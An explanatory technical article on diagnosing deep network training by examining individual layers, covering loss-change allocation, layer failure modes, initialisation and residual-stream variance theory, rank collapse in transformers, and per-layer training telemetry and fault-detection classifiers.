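# Diagnosing and improving deep network training by examining individual layers

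## Layers, training and the ways a layer can fail

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of simple steps called layers. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside all the layers together until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers follow its progress mainly through the loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. A falling loss shows that the network as a whole is improving, but not which layers contribute most, which add almost nothing, and which depend on a pattern that will fail outside the training data. Researchers have therefore developed methods that examine layers one at a time, partly to understand trained networks and partly in the hope of training better ones.

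### A network with three weights

The difficulty already appears in a network of three layers with one adjustable number, or weight, in each. Suppose the input $x$ is the density of a shadow on an X-ray and the output $y$ is a severity score:

$$h_1 = w_1 x, \qquad h_2 = w_2 h_1, \qquad y = w_3 h_2$$

The intermediate values $h_1$ and $h_2$ are activations, the numbers a layer outputs for a given input. A layer's representation is the way its activations encode a whole set of inputs. A real layer has thousands or millions of weights and also applies a nonlinear function, most simply the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Without some nonlinearity, a chain of layers would be equivalent to a single multiplication. The example omits the ReLU because all the numbers here are positive, and the ReLU would leave them unchanged.

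Set every weight to 1, let $x = 1$, and let the correct score be 2. The output is 1, and if the loss is half the squared error, $L = \frac{1}{2}(y-2)^2$, it stands at 0.5. To improve the weights, the training procedure needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight moves. Backpropagation computes it by starting from the error at the output and multiplying backwards through the chain. For the first weight:

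$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1} = (y-2)\, w_3\, w_2\, x = -1$$

The other weights appear as factors in this gradient, so the training signal that reaches a layer depends on the other layers. By symmetry, all three gradients are −1 here. With a step size of 0.2, gradient descent raises each weight to 1.2, which raises the output to 1.728 and reduces the loss to 0.037. With a step size of 0.5, each weight goes to 1.5. Changing only one weight this way would have reduced the loss to 0.125, but changing all three raises the output to 3.375 and the loss to 0.945. The textbook *Deep Learning* (2016), as quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *A Gentle Introduction to Batch Normalization for Deep Neural Networks*, makes the general point that the gradient for each parameter is calculated as if the other layers stay fixed, while in practice training updates all the layers at once.

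The loss curve also doesn't show which layer improved. The score is correct whenever the three weights multiply to 2, so (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2) all bring the loss to zero. The gains from changing each weight separately also don't sum to the gain from changing them together. In the successful step above, each weight's change alone would have cut the loss by 0.18, for a sum of 0.54, but all three together cut it by only 0.463.

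Dividing the credit therefore requires a rule. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed Loss Change Allocation, which multiplies each weight's movement by its gradient and adds up the products over training. Because the gradient changes during a step, they averaged its values at the start, middle and end in the proportions 1, 4 and 1. In the small network, each of the three layers gets credit for 0.154 of the reduction, and the shares do sum to 0.463. Shares can be positive or negative, so the method can also show that a layer raised the loss.

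### The layers of real networks

The three-weight network is a small fully connected network, meaning that every output of a layer depends on every input. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, instead slide small filters across the image, using the same weights at every position. Each filter produces a channel, which is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Transformers, which today's language models are built on, process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers. A transformer layer means one block of attention, which moves information between positions, plus a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately.

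In transformers and in many image networks a layer does not replace its input. It adds to it:

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

This is a residual connection. The running sum is called the residual stream, and the term $f_l(x_l)$ is the layer's contribution. If an experimenter deletes a residual layer, the stream still reaches the next one, so removal is a natural diagnostic test here but not in a plain chain.

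Normalisation keeps the numbers in a workable range. For a fully connected layer with weights $W$, bias $b$ and nonlinearity $\phi$, Dive into Deep Learning's *Normalization Layers* gives batch normalisation as

$$h = \phi(\mathrm{BN}(Wx + b))$$

where BN takes each output unit, subtracts its mean over the current small batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In a convolutional layer one mean and one variance serve a whole channel. Transformers usually normalise across the numbers at a single position instead. In the Pre-LN version the normalisation applies to what enters each attention or feed-forward sublayer and leaves the residual stream itself alone, so the stream can grow from layer to layer.

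### Why layers, and not neurons or the whole model

Lan and colleagues applied their accounting to ResNet-20, a small convolutional network with residual connections, trained by gradient descent on small colour photographs. Over the course of training, the first and last layers each *raised* the loss, while every other layer lowered it and the overall loss fell as usual. The pattern held across ten runs. In two simpler networks trained on handwritten digits, every layer lowered the loss, so first and last layers do not always raise it.

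The effect appears only when the contributions of a layer's weights are added together. In an average training step, only 50.66% of the ResNet's weights helped, and the share was close to half in every layer, including the two that did harm. The method takes a lot of computation because it needs gradients over the entire training set, and the 2019 experiments left out standard ingredients such as data augmentation and a decaying learning rate. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applied the method to translation models.

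Layers are also practical to work with because engineers can freeze a layer, give it its own learning rate, reinitialise it or remove it. The number of layers is manageable too. The 2019 language model GPT-2 XL has 48 layers but, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, 307,200 neurons (the hidden units inside its feed-forward networks).

A layer's total contribution can hide what its individual neurons are doing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as adding one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Two strongly active neurons with opposite vectors would cancel, and the layer's contribution would look small. Explaining how a network arrived at a particular answer usually requires studying units smaller than a layer. Many researchers have used sparse autoencoders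 to do this. These are separate networks trained to re-express activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that ordinary feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

A public dispute over how interpretable neurons are began in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimated from a preliminary audit that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objected that the essay's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable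 Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) replied that the number of neurons needed per token to stay within that margin grows with model size, from about 14,000 to 286,000 across the Gemma 3 family.

Cammarata's essay also discusses InceptionV1, an early image network whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. He attributes this to the architecture and reports that ordinary architectural improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with the same model size and training data. If he is right, researchers who inspected those neurons one by one were looking at symptoms of a fault in the layer. This is one researcher's informal account, and a network whose neurons are easier to interpret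 doesn't necessarily perform better.

### Four failures

A layer can go wrong in at least four ways, and a single measurement often fits several of them.

Training cannot adjust a layer's weights sensibly when the activations coming in, or the gradients coming back, are too small or too large. This is the problem of vanishing and exploding signals. In the three-weight network, setting $w_2$ and $w_3$ to 0.01 multiplies the gradient of the first weight by 0.0001.

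A layer is redundant if removing or simplifying it barely changes a stated measure of performance. A layer is under-optimised if better weights exist for it with the rest of the network held fixed. In (2, 0.5, 1), for instance, changing the middle weight to 1 would give the correct score.

A layer has learned a misleading feature when it responds to something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not when the network is used. For example, suppose the first layer has a second input $z$ that indicates whether a film bears a stamp printed by one hospital, so that $h_1 = w_1 x + v z$. If every training film with a shadow has the stamp, and no other training film does, only the sum $w_1 + v$ affects the loss. The solution $w_1 = 0$, $v = 2$ fits the training data perfectly but gives a score of zero to a sick patient from any other hospital.

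A layer can be well optimised and still redundant. In (2, 1, 1), the middle layer multiplies by 1, so removing it changes nothing, but no other value would work better given its neighbours. A layer can also be redundant *because* it is under-optimised. For example, training may have barely changed a residual layer, so that it adds almost nothing to the stream. Removing it does no damage, but a better-fitted version might have lowered the loss. A removal test gives the same result in both cases, and only a search for better weights can distinguish them.

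A tiny gradient is just as easy to misread, since it can mean that a layer gets too little signal to learn or that it has nothing left to learn. In the limiting case, $w_2$ is frozen at 0.5 and receives no updates. The other weights can still grow until $w_1 w_3 = 4$, which makes the output correct and 0.5 the best possible value for $w_2$. The layer is then not under-optimised, even though it never trained, and it is not redundant, because removing it would double the output to 4. Something similar may have happened when Lan and colleagues froze the first layer of their ResNet at its random starting values, since the other layers adjusted and performance did not suffer. Conversely, a residual layer with healthy gradients can settle at a contribution near zero because the task needs no more depth.

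Misleading features complicate diagnosis. A layer that detects the stamp can have unremarkable activations and gradients, yet prevent weights elsewhere from learning. Every gradient in the network contains the output error as a factor, so once the network has used the stamp to reduce that error to zero on the training films, no gradient remains to train any weight to detect the shadow. An engineer who found those idle weights might well diagnose a weak signal and miss that the stamp was the cause.

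Whether such a layer is redundant depends on the test data. Suppose a residual layer adds the stamp's effect to the stream. Removing it ruins the predictions on stamped films but changes nothing on unstamped ones, where the layer was adding zero. Whether the layer is under-optimised also depends on the data and the measure. No other weights would give a lower training loss, but some would do better on films from several hospitals. Calling a layer redundant or under-optimised therefore means little unless both are specified.

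### Description, diagnosis and remedy

A claim about a layer can be a description (it looks different from the others), a diagnosis (it causes the fault) or a remedy (changing it helps). Each kind of claim needs its own evidence.

A description needs a measurement that is consistent across training runs and differs from what an uninformative network would produce. The second condition is easy to neglect. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a brain-imaging study in which standard analyses found regions "predictive" of social emotions in a dead fish. They point out that common methods for explaining networks, including some causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. They recommend treating each finding as a statistical estimate and testing it against explicit alternatives.

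Diagnosing a faulty layer requires altering it while holding the rest of the network fixed, checking whether the fault goes away, and then making comparable changes to other layers as a control. Without these tests, it is easy to pick the wrong layer. If $w_1$ is 100, for example, the last layer of the three-weight network produces enormous activations even though its own weight is only 1. Interventions can also mislead, because neighbouring layers adapt to each other. Changing the frozen 0.5 above to a more normal-looking 1 would spoil a network that worked.

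To show that a remedy works, researchers have to train the network with and without it, on the same data and computing budget and from several random starts, and compare a result that matters. They should also try the remedy on layers that the diagnosis did not single out, because if it helps equally there, the diagnosis contributed nothing to the improvement.

In the ResNet experiments, the first and last layers both raised the loss, but freezing them had different effects. Freezing the first layer stopped its harm, but the other layers then reduced the loss by less, and the network ended up no better. Freezing the last layer lowered the final training loss because the harm avoided was greater than the reduction in the other layers' help. Cutting that layer's learning rate to a tenth produced a similar allocation of loss changes across layers. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer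 lagged behind the others in an oscillating training process. The success of freezing is consistent with that explanation, but also with others in which the layer simply moves too fast.

A remedy can stay in use even after the explanation for it changes. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015 on the grounds that the distribution of each layer's inputs keeps shifting as earlier layers change. Fleuret's *Batch normalization* quotes the passage. *Dive into Deep Learning* now gives scale invariance as the clearest explanation for the wide range of learning rates that normalised networks tolerate. If a layer's weights are multiplied by ten, the normalisation divides the ten out again.

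## What theory predicts about signals passing through many layers

In the three-weight network, the gradient of the first weight had the two later weights as factors. A deeper chain has more factors. Suppose each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.9 on its way back. After 50 layers, a gradient of 1 shrinks to $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005, which is called a vanishing gradient. If each layer multiplies it by 1.1 instead, it grows to about 117, which is called an exploding gradient. No single layer in either chain looks faulty, because a gain of 0.9 or 1.1 is unremarkable.

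Activations compound in the same way on the forward pass. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) point out that a scaling error of $\beta$ per layer becomes $\beta^L$ after $L$ layers, so training diverges if $\beta$ is above 1 and stalls if it is below. They also warn that weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, adds its own gradient, so the total gradient can look healthy when the part from the loss has vanished.

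In a real layer the gain is a matrix, which can shrink some directions while stretching others. Theorists mostly avoid this complication by tracking an average, the variance of the numbers at each layer.

### Starting weights that preserve the signal

Before training, an engineer fills the weights with random numbers, and the typical gain of a random layer is easy to calculate. Suppose each output $y_l$ of layer $l$ is a sum of $n$ inputs, each multiplied by its own random weight $w$ with mean zero. If the weights and inputs are independent, then

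$$\mathrm{Var}(y_l) = n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,E[x^2]$$

The inputs $x$ are the previous layer's outputs after the ReLU. Those outputs are symmetric around zero, so the ReLU removes half of their mean square, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_l) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)\,\mathrm{Var}(y_{l-1})$$

The variance stays constant if $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 2/n$, the rule He and colleagues proposed. The same calculation for gradients gives the same rule, except that $n$ counts the connections leaving a layer instead of those entering it. Satisfying either version is enough, because the mismatches cancel from layer to layer, leaving only a ratio between the widths at the two ends of the network.

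Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published an earlier rule in 2010. According to He and colleagues, Glorot and Bengio treated the activations as linear, which removes the factor of one half and gives $\mathrm{Var}(w) = 1/n$. In a ReLU network with this rule, the signal shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at every layer, or about 2,000 over 22 layers and 33,000 over 30. He and colleagues trained image classifiers of both depths with each rule. At 22 layers both networks converged, but the one with the new rule began to improve sooner. At 30 layers the network with the older rule stalled completely.

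The arithmetic also explains why some versions of VGG, another image network of the period, had stalled when the initial weights in every layer had a standard deviation of 0.01. For a version with ten convolutional layers, the new rule gives standard deviations between 0.021 and 0.059, so 0.01 was too small by a factor of about two to six in each layer. Together, these errors shrank the gradient by a factor of about 17,000 between the tenth and second convolutional layers.

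Transformers can be even more sensitive, because attention exponentiates its scores before turning them into weights. In *Transformers Get Stable*, Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues (2024) calculated that the gradient through this step depends exponentially on the variance of the scores. When they doubled the starting scale of the query and key weights, which produce the scores, the gradients grew 10,000-fold across a 192-layer model.

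### What changes when layers add

A residual layer adds its output to the stream. If 64 layers each add an independent random vector of norm 1, the vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their squared norms add up to 64 and the stream has norm 8. The 65th layer then adds a vector one eighth as long as the stream. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* that the layer would need to produce a vector of norm 8 to overwrite the stream. Variance grows in the same way as squared norm, because the variance of a vector's entries, when their mean is zero, is the squared norm divided by the number of entries.

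The example assumes that a layer's output stays the same size however large the stream becomes, and normalisation makes that true. De and Smith (2020) worked out how the variance grows with and without normalisation, for image networks with random starting weights, in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*. Without normalisation, each block's output has as much variance as its input, so the stream's variance doubles at every block and reaches about $2^l$ at block $l$. With batch normalisation inside the block, the output has a variance of about 1 whatever the input, so the stream's variance grows only linearly with $l$. Block $l$ then supplies a fraction $1/(l+1)$ of the variance of the sum.

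De and Smith regard these shrinking contributions as the reason very deep networks can be trained. If each block starts close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, the factors in the gradient's product start close to 1. They tested this by removing the normalisation and putting a learnable multiplier on each block's output. When the multiplier started at 1, a 16-layer network trained successfully on small colour photographs, but a 100-layer network did not. When it started at $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of blocks, a 1,000-layer network reached 94.2% accuracy, against 94.6% with batch normalisation. Starting it at zero worked equally well.

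One control shows that keeping the variance constant isn't enough. Dividing the sum by $\sqrt{2}$ after every block stops the variance from doubling, but the residual branch and the input still contribute equally, so each block remains far from the identity. With this change, the 100-layer network reached only 88.9% accuracy, and the 1,000-layer network did not train.

The Pre-LN transformer is in much the same position. Kedia and colleagues derived that its variance grows linearly with depth at initialisation, and checked their formulas to within 10% on models of up to 768 layers. For the gradient they found a hyperbola, which the simplified stream above reproduces. Each layer adds its own gradient to the one passing back along the stream, and normalisation divides the layer's part by the stream's standard deviation. With a stream variance of $l$, the gradient's variance therefore grows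 by a factor of $1 + 1/l$ at layer $l$. From the top of an $N$-layer network down to layer $k$, the product is

$$\prod_{l=k}^{N}\left(1+\frac{1}{l}\right) = \frac{N+1}{k}$$

In a 64-layer network, the gradient at the first layer has 65 times the variance of the gradient at the top, or about eight times the norm, which is manageable. In the original transformer design, called Post-LN, normalisation rescales the stream itself after every addition. The outputs of later layers then keep their size relative to the stream, but the gradient is multiplied by a similar factor at each layer. Kedia and colleagues calculate that it therefore grows or decays exponentially.

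### The near-identity argument

What De and Smith saw as a benefit at the start of training may be a cost if it lasts. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, gave the name "curse of depth" to the finding that the later layers of Pre-LN language models contribute less than the earlier ones, and blamed the growing variance of the stream. Their argument concerns the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each output number of a block changes when each input number changes slightly. For a Pre-LN sublayer $f$ it is

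$$\frac{\partial x_{l+1}}{\partial x_l} = I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x_l)}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LN}(x_l)}{\partial x_l}$$

The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual connection, which passes any change straight through. The other term contains everything the sublayer computes from its input. Layer normalisation divides by the stream's standard deviation $\sigma_l$, so its derivative shrinks as $1/\sigma_l$. In the 64-layer example, $\sigma$ has grown to eight times that of a single layer's output, so the sublayer responds to changes in the stream one eighth as strongly as it would with $\sigma = 1$. If this term becomes negligible, the block passes on its input and computes almost nothing new from it. Sun and colleagues plotted the Jacobians of Llama 2 7B and found them closer to the identity in deeper layers. Muhtar, Song and colleagues measured the same drift in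 models they trained themselves (*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, 2026).

A near-identity Jacobian doesn't prove that a block is redundant, though. A block that adds the same vector to every input has a Jacobian of exactly $I$, yet removing it could shift every prediction. A short vector can also matter if it points in the right direction. Suppose the choice between two words depends on the sign of the stream's component along one direction, and that component is −0.5 after the earlier layers. A layer that adds 1 along that direction reverses the choice, even if the stream has norm 8.

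To describe many layers together, Sun and colleagues bound the norm of the whole network's Jacobian by a product:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_L}{\partial x_1}\right\| \le \prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1+\frac{A}{\sigma_l}+\frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

They treat $A$ and $B$ as constants. If $\sigma_l^2$ grows exponentially, the terms shrink so quickly that the product stays below a fixed number however many layers the network has, so they conclude that very deep layers behave almost like the identity. If $\sigma_l^2$ grows linearly, the terms still shrink, but their sum keeps growing as layers are added. With $\sigma_l^2 = e^l$, the terms $A/\sigma_l$ for layers 21 to 64 add up to about $0.00007A$. With $\sigma_l^2 = l$, they add up to about $7A$, so many layers with weak individual effects could still have a large combined effect.

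(The published proof of the linear case has a slip. It uses terms of $A/k$, whereas a variance of $k$ gives $A/\sqrt{k}$. Correcting this makes the bound grow faster than the linear rate the paper gives, which leaves the contrast between the two cases intact.)

### Linear, sub-exponential or exponential

How fast the variance grows therefore matters, and the papers describe it differently. Kedia and colleagues derive linear growth at initialisation. Sun and colleagues describe the growth as exponential in their abstract, but they prove only that it lies between linear and exponential, a range they call sub-exponential. The bounded product depends on assuming exponential growth, the top of that range. Muhtar and colleagues use both descriptions. Their introduction calls the growth sub-exponential, while a lemma they adapt from Sun and colleagues assumes it is exponential. They caution that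 their theorems are only qualitative. These statements do not contradict each other mathematically, because the assumed exponential growth is one end of the proven range.

It is doubtful, however, that the top of the range describes a network that meets the paper's own assumptions. Sun and colleagues assume that activations and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and that attention spreads almost evenly over the tokens. Their derivation leads to a recursion of roughly this form, where $a$ is the variance a layer adds and $c$ reflects the correlation between its output and the stream:

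$$\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2 + c\,\sigma_l + a$$

With independence, $c$ is zero and the variance grows linearly, in agreement with Kedia and colleagues. With a fixed positive $c$, the standard deviation grows by about $c/2$ per layer, so the variance grows quadratically. The exponential upper bound comes from using the first layer's small $\sigma$ in every factor of the product, which overstates the growth at every later layer. Growth of $e^l$ would give a variance of about $6 \times 10^{27}$ after 64 layers. Sun and colleagues measured a variance of about 175 at the final layer of a trained model with 130 million parameters.

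There is also a simple limit. If every layer's output has norm 1, then 64 layers can't produce a stream longer than 64, even if all the vectors point the same way. Exponential growth requires outputs that get longer with depth, and this changes what happens to the layers' contributions:

| Output of each layer | Growth of the stream's variance | Norm after 64 layers | Next output relative to the stream |
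|---|---|---|---|
| Norm 1, independent directions | Linear | 8 | 0.125 |
| Norm 1, all in one direction | Quadratic | 64 | 0.016 |
| Independent directions, 32% of the stream's norm (starting from norm 1) | Exponential, 10% a layer | 21 | 0.32 |

In the exponential case the stream is longer than in the linear one, but each layer's relative contribution stays the same at every depth. This is hard to reconcile with the bounded product, because a layer whose output grows with the stream will usually also respond more strongly to its normalised input. $A$ would then grow with $\sigma_l$, and the ratio $A/\sigma_l$ would not shrink. An exception is a layer that adds a large vector that is nearly the same for every input, which lengthens the stream without responding to the input. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) notes, in its review of earlier work, that some trained transformers contain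 "massive activations", huge values that persist along the stream and behave like fixed biases.

The near-identity argument is more convincing without the exponential assumption. It requires only that the stream grow faster than the layers' sensitivity to their inputs, which is true even when the stream grows linearly and layer outputs stay the same size. In that case the layers' effect weakens gradually, to one eighth by layer 64, which gives no reason to expect a depth beyond which layers do nothing.

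### When the tokens become alike

Activations can keep a healthy norm and still lose information. In a transformer, this can happen when the representations of different tokens become nearly identical. Theorists call this rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are identical has rank one.

Attention gives each position a weighted average of vectors from all the positions it can see. With random starting weights the average is almost even, so in a model where every position sees all the others, every position receives nearly the same vector. Suppose two tokens have correlation $r$, and normalisation rescales the stream to a variance of 1 after each layer. Averaging over many tokens cancels what differs between them and leaves the part they share, which has variance $r$. Adding this to every position raises the shared variance from $r$ to $2r$ and the total from 1 to $1+r$, so the new correlation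 is

$$r' = \frac{2r}{1+r}$$

The correlation rises from 0.2 to 0.33 after one layer, 0.5 after two and 0.999 after twelve. The calculation leaves out the feed-forward networks, but the result is close to that of Noci and colleagues in 2022, who, according to Kedia and colleagues, found the tokens almost identical after twelve layers of an untrained model.

Once the tokens are identical, every weighted average of them is the same. Changing the attention weights then no longer affects the output, so the gradient for the queries and keys falls to zero. The size of the activations alone does not reveal this problem.

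Kedia and colleagues propose dropout as a remedy, which sets random activations to zero separately at each position, so the positions no longer receive exact copies of the same vector. With 10% dropout, the feed-forward networks also reduce any correlation above about 0.65, and the overall correlation settles below 1. Multiplying each block's output by $1/\sqrt{N}$ in an $N$-layer model prevents the collapse even without dropout. Pre-LN also slows the collapse, because the stream keeps growing and each shared vector makes up less of it.

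### Once training begins

These results describe networks with random weights, and researchers disagree about how long they remain accurate during training. Kedia and colleagues report that the variance still grew linearly in a 48-layer Pre-LN model after 100,000 training steps, and that the gradient still followed their hyperbola in a 64-layer model with 30 billion parameters after 150,000. Kim and colleagues tracked a model with 1.5 billion parameters over its first 6.3 billion tokens and found that the linear growth did not last. They describe the variance in trained Pre-LN models as growing exponentially with depth, and Sun and colleagues say the same of their 130-million-parameter model. The models and training settings differ, so both accounts may be right. The settings seem to matter a good deal, since Muhtar and colleagues found that stronger weight decay lowers the final layer's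 variance.

Franke and colleagues suggest that the change happens because later layers have to produce longer outputs to have any influence, so training favours weights that amplify those outputs. They suspect that most of the amplification comes from the learned scale inside each normalisation step. Kim and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they also normalised each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, the variance grew roughly linearly even in trained models.

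Training also breaks the assumption of independence. Kedia and colleagues' initialisation scheme multiplies the stream by $\lambda$ and each block's output by $\beta$, with $\lambda^2 + \beta^2 = 1$. For random weights, this keeps the variance constant for any $\beta$. But with $\beta^2 = 0.1$, the gradients had vanished after 50,000 training steps, because the blocks' outputs had become correlated with the stream and the two variances no longer simply added. The gradients did not vanish with $\beta^2 = 1/N$.

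A good start also doesn't guarantee a better trained network. In a 14-layer image classifier, where both starting rules work, He and colleagues measured an error of 33.8% with their rule and 33.9% with Glorot and Bengio's. Because layers of the same shape draw their starting weights from the same distribution, they differ in theory only by their depth. Theory can predict a smooth curve from the first layer to the last, but not that layer 17 in particular will learn to detect a hospital's stamp.

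## Measurements logged during training, and reports from large runs

Theory predicts how activations and gradients vary across the layers of an untrained network. Engineers have to measure them during training to see whether a particular layer departs from that pattern. The training program already computes every activation and gradient, so it can summarize them in a few numbers per layer and log these alongside the loss with little extra computation.

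### What engineers log

A layer's gradient norm is the length of the vector that contains the gradients of all its weights. A norm that shrinks steadily from the last layer to the first points to vanishing gradients, and a sudden jump during training means the next step may be large enough to do damage. But a layer's norm can also be small because the layer has nothing left to learn or because its weights are large. In a normalised layer, weights ten times larger give a gradient ten times smaller. A slow rise in the norm can also be harmless. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a successful language-model run in which the gradient norm drifted upwards until about halfway through and then fell, though it stayed above its starting level.

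Engineers can correct for the size of the weights by dividing the norm of each update by the norm of the weights. If the weights have norm 10 and a step moves them by 0.01, the ratio is 0.001. A layer whose ratio is far below its neighbours' is barely training, and one whose ratio is far above theirs may need a lower learning rate. Weights that start at zero have an infinite ratio at the first step, but this is a false alarm. De and Smith's block multipliers started at zero and trained well.

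The ratio can also hide a fault with some optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into updates). Muon, which several developers of large language models now use, reshapes the update of each weight matrix so that it is about equally strong in every direction. *Kimi K2* (2025), a technical report by the Kimi Team, describes a version that then scales the update so that its typical entry is 0.2 times the learning rate. A layer whose gradient has almost vanished therefore still gets a full-sized update, and its ratio looks normal.

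Activation scale, usually measured as the standard deviation of a layer's outputs or the norm of the residual stream, shows whether signals are vanishing or exploding on the forward pass. The normal scale depends on the architecture. In a Pre-LN transformer, the norm of the residual stream grows with depth even when nothing is wrong, and a few of the massive activations that Kim and colleagues mention can dominate it.

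In networks with ReLUs, engineers also count inactive units. A unit whose input is negative outputs zero and receives no gradient from that example. If the input is negative for every example, the unit is dead, and its own weights get no gradient that could reactivate it. A high count on a single batch is weak evidence of dead units, because random starting weights make about half of the outputs zero, and a unit that responds only to a rare pattern outputs zero most of the time. To tell a dead unit from a specialised one, the program has to track the same unit over many batches.

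Two further measurements concern attention. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query vector $q$, compares it with the key vector $k_j$ of every token it can see, and turns the scores into weights:

$$s_j = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, and the scores $s_j$ are the attention logits. The entropy of the weights, $-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$, measures how widely the head spreads its attention. For 1,000 tokens with equal logits, the entropy is 6.9. If one logit is 10 higher than all the others, that token gets 96% of the attention and the entropy falls to 0.48. If that logit is 30 higher, the other tokens together get less than a billionth of the attention, and the scores receive almost no gradient.

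Entropy close to the maximum in every head suggests rank collapse, in which the tokens become alike. Entropy close to zero means that each head puts nearly all its attention on a single token. According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), this second fault can develop when the largest logit grows steadily, often almost linearly, until attention is too peaked and the gradients spike. But a head that copies information from the preceding token should have entropy near zero, so a low value in a few heads is not a concern.

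The size of the largest logit is an even less reliable guide on its own, and its growth is a better warning. Attention weights depend only on the differences between logits, so a large maximum doesn't necessarily mean peaked attention. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) reports logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a working language model, with 26 to 28 heads above 100, the level at which the Kimi Team intervenes. The heads responsible were attention sinks, which send much of their attention to a few tokens whatever the text. During fine-tuning, the maximum stayed within 1% of its starting value.

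Logging these logits takes some care, because fast attention programs never store the full table of scores, and recomputing it would add a lot of computation at every layer. *Motif 3* (2026) monitors them with little extra computation by reusing the running maximum that its attention program already keeps for each row of the table. It reduces those maxima to one number per head and checks that number every ten steps.

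Training logs can record the gradient norm, update ratio, activation scale and share of inactive units for each layer, and the two attention measurements for each head. But many logs combine the gradients of all layers into a single norm, as in the *K2-V2* run, which can show that something is wrong but not where.

### Software that recognises faulty runs

A person can watch only so many curves, so researchers have trained classifiers to analyse them. In *Deep4ge*, Jahan (2026) built a test collection of 14,227 training runs from 59 programs posted on Stack Overflow. Jahan repaired the programs, then inserted known faults with 27 kinds of code change, such as setting a bad learning rate or removing a ReLU. The faults fall into seven categories: hyperparameters, loss function, weights, layer structure, optimiser, activation function and regularisation. Jahan retrained each altered program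 15 times and kept it only if its accuracy clearly differed from the original's. The software saved 26 measurements at every epoch, along with the loss and accuracy.

The classifiers did poorly on programs absent from their training data. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, reached an MCC of 0.150 from the final epoch and 0.227 from a summary of the full trajectory. No single epoch gave more than 0.19. The same classifier's F1 score of 0.816 from the final epoch is misleadingly high, because 69% of the runs were faulty and labelling every run faulty would score 0.818.

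In a second task, the classifier received only faulty runs and had to name the fault category. Its F1 score was 0.700 for weight faults, 0.384 for layer structure, 0.075 for the optimiser and zero for activation functions. The zero is surprising because activation faults are easy to see in Jahan's median loss curves, where the loss fails to converge within the first 18 epochs. The classifier often mistook them for optimiser faults. The collection has only 312 runs with activation faults, nearly all from recurrent networks (which read their input one step at a time), so the problem may be too few examples rather than too weak a signal.

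No classifier trained on this collection could identify the faulty layer, because the software computed a gradient norm for each layer but saved only summaries across layers, such as the minimum, median and maximum. A tiny minimum shows that some layer has a small gradient, but not which one. The collection also contains no transformers.

Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, got far better results on a different task. They trained 23,788 small image classifiers for up to 15 epochs each, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and use of batch normalisation, and tried to predict each run's outcome from its first five epochs. A run counted as a failure if its loss diverged or its final accuracy fell below a preset threshold, which was 45% for the residual network ResNet-18 on small colour photographs.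 In that setting, the predictor identified 270 of the 289 failures that had not yet happened, a recall of 0.934. Its precision of 0.957 implies about 12 false alarms among the 493 successful runs, which gives an MCC of about 0.91.

The gap between 0.91 and 0.227 probably comes more from the tasks than from the measurements. Naik and colleagues' predictor was trained on thousands of runs with the same architecture and data, and it was also given the run's hyperparameters and its accuracy so far. Jahan's classifier had to decide whether an unfamiliar program was doing worse than it should. When Naik and colleagues applied a predictor trained on ResNet-18 to a simple fully connected network, on the same photographs, its score for separating the better half of runs from the worse half fell from 0.996 to 0.716, where 0.5 is chance. They also concentrated their runs near the border between success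 and failure, so the error rates would differ in an ordinary search for good settings. Most of the missed failures looked like moderately successful runs for five epochs, then stalled just below the threshold for success or collapsed.

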